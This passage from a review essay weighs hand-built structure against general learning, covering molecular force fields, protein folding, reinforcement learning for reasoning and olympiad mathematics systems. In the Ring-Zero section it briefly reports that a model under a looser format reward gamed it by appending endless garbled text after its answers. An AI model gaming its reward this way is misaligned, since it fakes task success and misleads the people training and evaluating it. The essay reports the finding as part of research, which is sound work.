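It is not clear why symmetry has such a large effect. A molecule with 50 atoms has 150 coordinates, and accounting for rotation removes only three of them. If symmetry helped only by removing coordinates, one would expect a small change in the exponent, but eSEN's exponent was nearly three times the plain network's.

The choice of plain network may be part of the explanation. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary transformers because training became unstable as they grew, and the message-passing network they used instead got worse as they added layers. This weakness could explain some of its slow progress. Brehmer and colleagues compared two transformers of similar design and found no clear difference in the exponents, as one would expect if the quality of the general architecture matters a lot. But the two papers also used different tasks, so comparing them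 can't establish whether the choice of network explains their different results.

One result from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh is harder to explain this way. They varied the detail of the directional features within eSEN, and more detail gave a larger exponent. This is better evidence for the value of geometry than a comparison between four separately designed networks. They also tuned the other three networks for the task but took eSEN's settings from earlier work, so unequal tuning probably didn't favour eSEN.

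Sutton listed symmetries among the things researchers should leave machines to discover, and both papers are evidence against that advice at the scales they tested. Across both papers, the plain network did better only at budgets below the point where eSEN caught up. But the largest collision run used 50 million times less compute than the largest published training run, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh describe their experiments as academic in scale. They also didn't test the extra pretraining that some successful non-equivariant force fields use, which could change how the general method improves.

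### What protein models dropped

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and predicting the shape from the sequence was an open problem in biology for half a century. The best-known prediction systems have used less built-in structure with each new version.

| System | Alignments of related proteins | Pair table with triangle updates | Built-in rotational symmetry |
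|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Yes, in a smaller role | Yes | No |
| SimpleFold (2025) | No | No | No |

DeepMind designed AlphaFold 2 around what researchers knew about proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the paper that introduced it, attributes the system's accuracy to architecture and training based on evolutionary, physical and geometric constraints. The evolutionary information comes from aligning the sequences of related proteins. If two positions tend to mutate together, the amino acids there probably touch in the folded protein.

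AlphaFold 2 stores a list of numbers for every pair of amino acids. *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2 are changing structural biology* describes this pair table as a generalised form of the contact map, an older kind of table that recorded only which amino acids touch. Triangle updates keep the pair table's entries consistent with one another. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so the network uses the entries for those two pairs to revise the entry for A and C.

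AlphaFold 3 also predicts the shapes of DNA, RNA and small molecules bound to proteins. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its designers found that equivariant architectures offered no benefit and used a non-equivariant network with data augmentation. The designers kept the pair table and the triangle updates. Dropping the geometric machinery had some drawbacks. AlphaFold 3 generates atom positions directly, and DeepMind reported that it sometimes produces molecules of the wrong handedness or predicts ordered structure where a protein is disordered. To reduce the second problem, DeepMind added predictions from an earlier AlphaFold to the training data.

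Wang, Lu and colleagues at Apple (2025) went further with *SimpleFold*, which treats folding much like generating a picture from a caption, with the amino-acid sequence as the caption. During training, they mix a known structure with random noise, and the network learns which way to move each atom to get from the noise to the structure. To fold a new protein, it starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them in many small steps. The network consists of standard transformer blocks and learns rotational symmetry from randomly rotated examples.

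Wang and colleagues describe their largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, as competitive in accuracy with the leading systems. A version with 100 million parameters reached about 90% of the largest model's performance and runs on an ordinary laptop. These results are strong evidence that a network can predict protein structures well without a pair table or triangle updates.

But SimpleFold doesn't show that a general network could have solved the problem first. Its largest model trained on 9 million structures, of which laboratories had measured only about 160,000. The rest were predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, which both have a pair table. Without those predictions, SimpleFold would have had about one fiftieth of its training data. DeepMind's searchless chess network also trained on another system's output, the evaluations produced by Stockfish.

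SimpleFold also reads each sequence through ESM2, a language model already trained on a huge number of protein sequences, from which it can learn some of the evolutionary patterns that AlphaFold 2 gets from alignments. SimpleFold keeps a few built-in chemical facts too. The network receives a standard local shape for each amino acid, calculated by a rule-based program, and an extra training term rewards it for getting the distances between nearby atoms right.

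SimpleFold had a larger network and more training data than earlier folding models, so the comparison held neither data nor compute equal. To find the scale at which built-in structure loses its advantage, researchers would need to train an AlphaFold-style network and a plain transformer on the same measured structures, with the same compute, at several scales. They would also have to decide whether the plain transformer may use a protein language model, since the data and compute used to pretrain that model would count towards the total.

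### Structure that comes back in another form

A similar question arises when people give a large language model a table, a graph or a molecule written out as text. If the model handles these as well as a purpose-built network, engineers may no longer need the network. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data and found that language models had not generally replaced purpose-built networks. He concluded that specialisation is "relocated rather than eliminated."

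When researchers removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems, the systems performed as well or better, and they trained and ran up to a thousand times faster. In another experiment, researchers gave the same model the same graph and question, and changed only how they described the graph in words. Accuracy varied by 5 to 62 percentage points, depending on the task. A network designed for graphs would not have this problem, because it takes the connections directly as input.

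Rezaee also found that text was enough in some cases. Language models did well on tables with very few labelled examples, and on collections of linked facts whose items had informative descriptions. In other fields, researchers tried text or sequences alone and then added structure back. For instance, some protein language models now take as input symbols that describe a protein's three-dimensional shape.

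This is good evidence against the idea that a network can pick up any kind of structure through language, but weaker evidence against general learning. Rezaee points to TabPFN, a network for tables that has no language model and no architecture made specially for tables. Its advantage comes mainly from training on a vast number of artificial data sets. The studies he reviewed covered models of a particular size at a particular time, so they show that a gap existed but not whether it shrinks. He proposes a controlled experiment to measure the gap directly, but nobody has run it yet. He also screened the papers alone, and a check against a second rater found only moderate agreement.

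*Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a transformer suits all kinds of text equally well. Each unit in a neural network adds up its inputs and passes the total through a fixed curve, normally the same standard one everywhere. The researchers instead let training shape two curves for a particular data set, then froze them and trained new models from scratch, carrying over only 128 numbers.

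The researchers trained over 6,000 models, and the tuned curves helped on all seven data sets, which covered English, computer code and school mathematics. Curves tuned on English also worked well on code, while those tuned on mathematics made models worse at both. When they scrambled the token order before tuning, the curves worked very poorly, so the useful ones must have captured something about how the text is organised.

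The models trained on equal amounts of text, and the final training runs were directly comparable. But the comparison leaves out the compute used in an earlier phase, when several networks trained together to find the curves that the tuned models use. The models were also small, with 40 to 120 million parameters, and Teney and colleagues say it is an open question whether the gains last in larger ones.

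Their result partly supports both sides of the dispute. It supports Baum and Zador's idea that a very short inherited code can make learning easier. But gradient descent, rather than people, found the code, much as Sutton would want a general method to discover its own assumptions.

### A reward that the larger model did not need

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct recent claim that scale removes the need for hand-designed help. The team trained two pretrained language models, with 104 billion and one trillion parameters, by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers, but without worked solutions written by people. The smaller model needed a hand-designed reward to organise its reasoning clearly and check its own work, but the larger one began to number its steps and verify its answers without that reward.

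The larger model also learned faster. On AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, it solved 89% of the problems after 3,600 training steps, while the smaller model solved 72% after 5,200. Tang and colleagues present this as support for the bitter lesson.

The two runs used the same training settings but different amounts of compute. The larger model uses 63 billion parameters to process each token and the smaller one uses 7.4 billion. If their answers were about equally long, the larger model's run took roughly six times as much computation, even with fewer steps. Its pretraining probably also took more. Two sizes are too few to fit a curve, so the experiment can't show at what scale the extra reward stopped being useful, or whether much longer training would have made it unnecessary for the smaller model.

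People still designed much of the larger model's training. They gradually raised the limit on answer length, sorted problems into three levels of difficulty, and trained the model on shortened versions of its own best solutions. They also kept a simple reward for correctly formatted answers. In tests on the smaller model, a looser version of this reward let it earn reward while adding endless garbled text after its answer.

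Tang and colleagues tested the effect of removing individual components only on the smaller model, because doing so on the larger one would have taken too much computation. The larger model may therefore have been able to do without more of this help, or some of it may have been essential. The parts they kept are general training techniques rather than facts about mathematics, so they are the kind of human contribution Sutton accepts.

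Another of their results suggests that the larger model's advantage was in discovering good solutions rather than in being able to use them. When they trained the smaller, 104-billion-parameter model on solutions from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, its AIME 2024 score rose to 86%. It could evidently reason much better than it had learned to by trial and error. SimpleFold, which learned from the predictions of more specialised systems, may be similar. In both cases, a method that seems to need less structure could be getting that structure from training data that another model produced.

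### Knowing about a domain and concentrating on it

AlphaFold is often cited as proof that specialised systems beat general ones, but "specialised" can mean either that people built knowledge of proteins into the system or only that the system spends all its training on proteins. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) separate these two meanings in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They accept the bitter lesson and expect that engineers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold. They still think such a system will do better if it concentrates on proteins.

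Systems from earlier in this dispute fit all four combinations.

| | People wrote in much of the knowledge | The system learned most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrates on one domain or task at a time | DENDRAL, Deep Blue | AlphaZero, SimpleFold |
| Covers many domains | Cyc | Large language models |

AlphaZero's success at chess is not evidence for hand-coding, even though each of its networks plays only one game. A language model's loss to a chess program also doesn't show that people must hand-code knowledge of chess.

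Goldfeder and colleagues argue for concentrating on few tasks because a system that divides its limited compute and weights among many has less for each, and because training on one task can interfere with another. They also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, but it adds little to their argument when the tasks have patterns.

The exponent *b* in the error formula is a rough guide to how much accuracy a system loses by dividing its compute. Suppose a developer splits a fixed budget equally among 1,000 tasks that have nothing in common. The error on each task is then 1,000^*b* times what it would have been with the whole budget. If *b* is 0.05, the error rises by only 40%, which many users would accept in return for one system that does all the tasks. If *b* is 0.4, as for eSEN, the error is 16 times as high.

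Real tasks usually have something in common, which reduces the loss and can turn it into a gain. Learning to program may help a model reason about other things, though neither skill is of much use in a protein model. Teney and colleagues found signs of both the gain and the loss. Curves tuned on English also helped with code. But on school mathematics, tuning raised the accuracy of a model trained on every type of question by 1.3%, compared with 3.5% to 7.5% for models each trained on a single type.

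## Do language models owe their ability to computation or to human knowledge?

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge through training, but people wrote the text they are trained on. Whether their success supports the case for general learning depends partly on whether the knowledge in that text counts as built in by people.

### The loophole in the bitter lesson

In his essay, Sutton warns researchers against building their own knowledge of a field into a system. Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argues that this leaves a loophole for the knowledge of everyone whose writing ends up in the training data. Rogers, a language researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, thinks Sutton's examples from chess and Go make the loophole easy to miss. A game program can generate as much experience as it needs, choose which positions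 to practise, and get equally reliable information from every game. Developers of language models, by contrast, have to train on whatever people happened to write, and the quality of that text depends on why they wrote it.

Language models draw on an enormous amount of human work. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens of text from web pages and e-books. Someone who wrote 1,000 tokens an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need about seven million years to produce that much, compared with the roughly 2,000 person-years that went into Cyc.

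Models can now write training text themselves, but Rogers argues in a post for the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, that the model writing the text relies on the same human knowledge. She accepts that such text can teach a model what a good summary looks like, but not that it can supply new facts to summarise. Her argument is strong for facts that nobody can work out by reasoning, such as what a court decided last week, but weaker in mathematics and programming, where software can check results a model has worked out for itself.

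Sutton was also unsure whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson, and called it an interesting question in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 26 September 2025. Rogers quotes him as saying that they clearly use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He wondered whether they would run out of data and lose to systems that learn from experience, which would fit the pattern he described in his essay.

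The opposing reply is that nobody hand-coded what language models learned from text. Cyc's engineers had to decide how to express each fact in logic, whereas DeepSeek's engineers didn't need to understand the chemistry or law in their training data, because the same general method extracted knowledge from all of it. Text alone was also not enough, since much of it existed for years before anyone could afford to train a large network on it.

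Computation alone isn't enough either. According to the corrected version of DeepMind's scaling formula, a model of unlimited size trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have an error of about 1.89. A model ten times Chinchilla's size would reach about the same error with ten times as much text. Because computation and text each limit what the other can achieve, nobody can credit a fixed share of a model's ability to either one. It is more useful to ask how much a learner could have found by trial and error without the text.

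### What pretraining saves a search

Suppose a problem has a 500-token answer, and a model picks each token from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible answers. If only one is right, a random guess succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰, which is far too low for any feasible amount of computation to find the answer by guessing. Even if 10⁵⁰⁰ different wordings counted as right, the probability would be only 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

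Suppose a pretrained model gets the answer right once in a thousand tries. A model with seven billion parameters needs about 7 × 10¹² operations to write 500 tokens, so a thousand tries take about 7 × 10¹⁵, which is negligible next to the largest training runs. In Achille and Soatto's terms, pretraining has shortened the search from about 8,300 bits to 10. Most of those bits cover ordinary spelling, grammar and notation rather than insight into the problem, but a random search would have to get them right too.

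Reinforcement learning builds on these occasional successes. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each question and gives each answer a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in a group of 16 is right and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is about 3.9, while each wrong answer gets about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model then learns nothing from exactly the problems beyond its ability. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries would produce at least one right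 answer in about 1.6% of groups of 16, so it could still occasionally learn from such problems.

AlphaGo Zero could start from random play, but Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, think starting from scratch is nearly impossible for a language model because it has so many more possible outputs than a Go program. DeepSeek had a related difficulty when it tried AlphaZero's tree search on a pretrained model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team had to limit how many continuations the search could explore from each point, which could leave it stuck on mediocre solutions. They also struggled to train a network to score unfinished answers well enough to guide the search.

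### Learning to reason from right answers

DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Software rewarded the model for correct final answers in mathematics and for programs that passed their tests, with a further reward for using the right format. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its score on AIME 2024, the school competition that Tang and colleagues later used, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches.

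This is good evidence that people don't have to demonstrate such reasoning specially for the model. Demonstrations could even hurt performance. To make a more readable successor, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, and an early version scored only 59.0% on the same test. The team attributed the low score to the small data set, and further training raised the score to 79.8%.

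But *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that R1-Zero's pretraining text contained a large amount of mathematics and code, including step-by-step reasoning, and that some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The team thinks training on this text enabled the model to generate plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

To rule out copying from other AI systems' reasoning, DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before the first reasoning models appeared. After about 10,000 training steps, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-following version. This supports the view that reinforcement learning can develop reasoning strategies without another AI's examples, although the model had learned mathematics from human writing. The result depends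 heavily on the starting model, since DeepSeek's earlier attempts with two other small models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, had produced no meaningful improvement on AIME.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or sharpen it?

Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning gives a model abilities that its pretrained base model did not have. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If reinforcement learning adds abilities, the trained model should stay ahead when both models have hundreds of tries, but if it only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should catch up.

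In one experiment they trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Practised problems, one try | New problems, one try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model was nearly three times as likely to solve a new problem on its first try, but the share of problems it could solve in 256 tries fell. The researchers found a similar pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters, and on programming problems and questions about images. On AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a repetition with a 14-billion-parameter model that cost three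 dollars, in which the base model again solved more problems than the trained version when given 64 tries.

A model given many tries can reach a correct answer by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. In five of six clear cases, at least one solution used correct reasoning. A lucky guess is also very unlikely to pass all the tests on a programming problem. Guessing probably inflated some of the mathematics scores, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern.

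Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA replied in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks on which the original had failed at every attempt. Gains tended to be largest where the original was weakest, and on some mathematics tests the trained model did no better than the original when both had many tries. ProRL is evidence that short training on one subject can underestimate what reinforcement learning adds. However, its starting model had already learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, in addition to human text.

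Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a four-billion-parameter model whose score on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% after reinforcement learning. To find which token choices accounted for the improvement, they had the base model write each answer but used the trained model's token wherever the two models ranked different tokens first. This changed only about 4% of the tokens, yet it raised the score to 18.4%, about nine tenths of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%. That word contains no mathematics, so it must have brought out an ability the base model already had.

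But a simple form of sharpening didn't reproduce the gain. When Zhang and colleagues used a sampling method that made the base model's likeliest answers even likelier, its results on AIME didn't consistently improve. The trained model had learned a small number of important decisions that the base model's probabilities didn't favor.

Even a real increase in ability can come from improving skills the model already had. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a billion tries, so no feasible number of tries would show that it can. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem 21% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities in this way, by strengthening simple steps until the model can combine them.

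It is less clear whether training can also teach the model to combine steps in the first place. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned two-part algebra problems from examples, then improved on problems with three to five parts through reinforcement learning. Without the two-part examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier experiment, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

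One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning adds new abilities only when the problems are neither too easy nor too hard. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial tasks to control what the model saw at each stage of training. Reinforcement learning let the model solve more problems within 128 tries only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were difficult but within reach. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes this as the current consensus. Tang and colleagues suggest that discovery and sharpening happen one after the other in a single training run.

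Training on another model's solutions can help a model solve problems that its own attempts fail to solve. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same kind of model reached 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

Cai and colleagues used far fewer solutions. In each of three rounds, they trained a model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems the model rarely or never solved, then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised the average share of problems solved within 256 tries by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Solutions to about 60 problems can't contain much of mathematics, but they can provide the first successes that reinforcement learning needs. They also chose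 practice problems to suit each model, so the solutions may not account for the whole gain.

The models these researchers tested on AIME had all learned from human text before reinforcement learning began. Even if reinforcement learning adds a great deal, their results don't show that it could have produced the same abilities without that earlier training.

### Experts who write examples instead of rules

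AI companies also pay people to produce knowledge specifically for training. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments, in which models practise tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who credits part of the progress on benchmarks to billions of dollars spent on doctors, PhDs and other experts. Millidge calls this "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". Experts helped write the rules for those earlier systems, and now they write questions and examples of their reasoning for a model to imitate.

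Rogers sees something similar in how developers choose pretraining text, which is to test different mixtures and keep the ones that raise scores on selected benchmarks. She compares this to replacing hundreds of handwritten patterns with hundreds of examples of each pattern. This approach works well for common cases, because a small number of patterns make up much of language, but nobody knows which of the many rare patterns are missing. She also reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks current reinforcement learning takes more knowledge engineering than pretraining does.

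Rogers also cites FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had privileged access to its data, and the creators did not disclose this at the time. Rogers takes it as a sign that even OpenAI found task-specific human knowledge to be the best strategy. This is weak evidence, because access to the problems doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them. Rogers notes that Google's Gemini 3 reportedly did better without such access.

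The comparison with expert systems depends on how well the skills a model learns from expert-written examples transfer to other fields. MYCIN's rules about infections were no help in configuring a computer, but an example written for one profession might make a model better at another. If so, a limited amount of expert work could improve a model in many fields.

In Yue and colleagues' results, training transferred well to new problems at first but much less later. In the first 150 steps, the model's score rose by 16 points on the practised problems and 15 on the new ones. In the next 300 steps, it rose by another 16 on the practised problems but only 3 on the new ones. Early training evidently taught the model something general, perhaps including how to set out an answer properly. By the end, the model had gone through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times, so much of the later gain was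 probably specific to them. Training on more varied problems might have transferred better.

*OMEGA* (2025) found worse transfer to combinations of skills. After reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills, models often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed when a problem required two together. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. These results suggest that models trained on isolated skills do not automatically combine them, but later models have trained on a much wider range of tasks.

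Patel took the demand for training environments as a sign that human-level AI was not close. If models were soon going to learn on the job as people do, he argued, there would be little point in teaching them each piece of software in advance. He gave the example of a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. Developers could easily train a classifier to do this, but it would not be worth building a new one for every small task and every laboratory's way of preparing slides.

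Companies might also buy training environments just because it is cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it. Patel accepts this for tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs require too much company-specific knowledge to be taught this way. What models fail to learn at work is therefore better evidence for his argument than what companies buy.

A reader commenting on Patel's essay argues that practice in enough different environments might produce a general ability to handle new situations, much as pretraining on varied text produced common sense. AI agents might eventually build these environments themselves. In that case, expert-written data would be a temporary aid, like the human games used to train AlphaGo but not AlphaGo Zero.

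Patel answered this kind of optimism by saying that reinforcement learning had no well-established public scaling law like the ones for pretraining. He cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that compute for reinforcement learning would have to grow about a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. Ord inferred this from a few published charts, so the figure is very uncertain, and better training methods could change it.

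### Learning without human examples

Absolute Zero, introduced in 2025 by researchers at Tsinghua University and other institutions, trains a language model by reinforcement learning without human problems or solutions. The model sets its own exercises, each involving a short program, its input and its output. It then has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answers. The model also earns a reward for setting exercises that it solves only some of the time, because exercises that it always or never solves teach it nothing.

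The team reported that this raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on programming and mathematics tests by about ten points. The model did better overall than comparable ones that had practised on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. It improved in mathematics even though all its exercises were about code, so at least some of what it learned transferred.

Absolute Zero still started from a pretrained model that had been trained on a lot of human-written code. Larger starting models also gained more, about 6 points at 3 billion parameters and 13 at 14 billion. People had designed Python, with its built-in lists, loops and functions, and the researchers had chosen the three kinds of exercise. The table compares what people supplied to this and other systems.

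| System | Text for pretraining | Practice problems | Worked solutions after pretraining | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | None | None | None | Rules of the game |
| Absolute Zero | Yes | None | None | Python interpreter |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Yes | Yes | None | Answer keys and program tests |
| Cai and colleagues' models | Yes | Yes | For about 60 problems, from a teacher | Answer keys |

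AlphaZero is the only one of these systems that learned without human text, and it learned only board games. Sutton's plan for agents that learn mainly from experience would extend this approach to the real world. Such an agent would first have to get through a long period in which nearly every attempt fails.

Even that agent would depend on people for some subjects. Rogers thinks this is unavoidable wherever human knowledge is a large part of what the system has to model, as in language. An agent could learn to help customers by dealing with them instead of reading about them, but she points out that the customers would then suffer from its mistakes.

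## Mathematics and novel puzzles: general models against purpose-built systems

An agent can learn to solve mathematical problems and abstract puzzles by trial and error without harming anyone, and a grader or a computer can usually detect its mistakes. Researchers have tried both purpose-built systems and general language models in these two areas, often on the same problems.

The best-known test is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Contestants write full proofs for six problems, each worth seven points, over two sessions of four and a half hours.

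### Adding points to a diagram

Suppose two sides of a triangle are equal, and a student wants to prove that the angles opposite them are equal too. The student can draw a line from the corner where the equal sides meet to the midpoint of the third side, which splits the triangle into two triangles with matching sides. The problem doesn't mention the midpoint, so the student has to think of adding it. Harder problems can need several such points, and there are infinitely many to choose from.

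*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, which combines a hand-built deduction engine with a language model. The engine applies rules about angles, lengths and ratios until it proves the theorem or can deduce nothing new. If the theorem is still unproven, the language model adds a point to the diagram and the engine runs again.

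The language model learned without any human proofs. The researchers generated nearly a billion random sets of starting assumptions, had the engine deduce what followed, and traced which points each conclusion depended on. Some proofs relied on points that the theorem didn't mention, and those points became examples of useful additions. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, and about 9 million of the proofs included added points.

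The team then tested several systems on 30 IMO geometry problems.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Deduction rules | 7 |
| Deduction rules and algebra (AlphaGeometry's engine) | 14 |
| The engine, with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| The engine, with points from hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine solved 14 problems by itself and 11 more with the trained model's suggestions. GPT-4 was trained on much broader data, but its suggestions raised the engine's total only from 14 to 15.

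Later results weakened this evidence that a solver needs to learn where to put new points. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that a solver that adds points at random also solves 25 of the 30 problems, and one that chooses them with simple heuristics solves 28. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reports solving 21 without any learning, by combining deduction rules with Wu's method, a decades-old procedure that turns geometry into equations. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry raised its total to 27.

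A generator that knows little about geometry can compensate by trying many new points if an engine can check each one quickly. These solvers used different engines and different amounts of computation, so we can't determine from their totals how much AlphaGeometry's language model contributed. But their results show that most of the 30 problems can be solved without a language model.

Hand-built engines can only solve problems that their language can express. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Le and Luong (2025) extended AlphaGeometry's language to cover 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. The share of all these problems that the system solved rose from 54% to 84%. If it had kept solving the same proportion of the problems it could express, the wider coverage alone would have raised the total to 72%. On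 that rough estimate, more than half of the improvement came from people extending the language.

### Proof as a game for one player

AlphaProof, the DeepMind program that Silver and Sutton gave as their main example of learning from experience, covers other branches of mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets software check every step. A user gives Lean a short command, called a tactic, such as one to simplify an expression, and Lean shows what is left to prove.

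*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats formal theorem proving as a game. The position is whatever remains to prove, a move is a tactic, and every move loses one point, so shorter proofs score higher. As in AlphaZero, a neural network guides a tree search, but this one estimates how much of the proof remains instead of who will win. Unlike a chess move, a tactic can split a problem into several parts, and the program must prove all of them to complete the proof.

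A program that learns mathematics needs a large supply of different problems, whereas one that learns chess can start every game from the same position. AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. A language model then translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Mistranslations did little harm because AlphaProof could still practise on them.

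For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains after seeing the problem. It generates many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and practises on them before returning to the original. The table shows how this affected its results on past IMO problems outside geometry. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

| Computation per problem | Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|---:|
| 2 TPU minutes | Tree search | 33.2% |
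| 12 TPU hours | Tree search | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU days | Training on variants | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU days | Training on variants | 58.3% |

Using 360,000 times as much computation raised the share by 25 percentage points. The main training run took about 80,000 TPU days and greatly reduced how much search AlphaProof needed. By the end of the run, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of these problems with 300 simulations per problem, a level earlier versions couldn't reach even with far more simulations. Jones found a similar trade-off between training and search in Hex.

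AlphaProof's learning method is general, but its environment contains a lot of human work. Mathematicians had built Mathlib, Lean's library of definitions and theorems, and the DeepMind team added about 100 elementary theorems and some tactics. The library didn't support olympiad geometry well enough, so the team left that subject to AlphaGeometry 2.

At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, including one that only five contestants solved, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. The two unsolved problems were in combinatorics. The combined score was one point short of gold.

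### Gold medals in ordinary language

A year later, two general-purpose language models did better without using a formal language. Each solved five of the six problems, according to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025).

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think (2025) | OpenAI's experimental model (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
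| Form of the problems | Formal languages | Ordinary language | Ordinary language |
| Time | Two to three days for each AlphaProof solution | Contest time | Contest time |
| Graders | Mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers | IMO coordinators | Three former IMO medallists |

The two 2025 scores came from different kinds of graders. Google DeepMind (2025) had IMO coordinators grade and certify Gemini's proofs by the criteria they use for students. OpenAI chose its own graders, who marked each proof independently, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025). Five human contestants got full marks that year, but neither model did.

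In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* quotes Xiaohongshu as saying that no language model had previously achieved this under official judging. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports that seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. Both AI scores come from the companies' own announcements, so they are weaker evidence than DeepMind's certified result from the year before.

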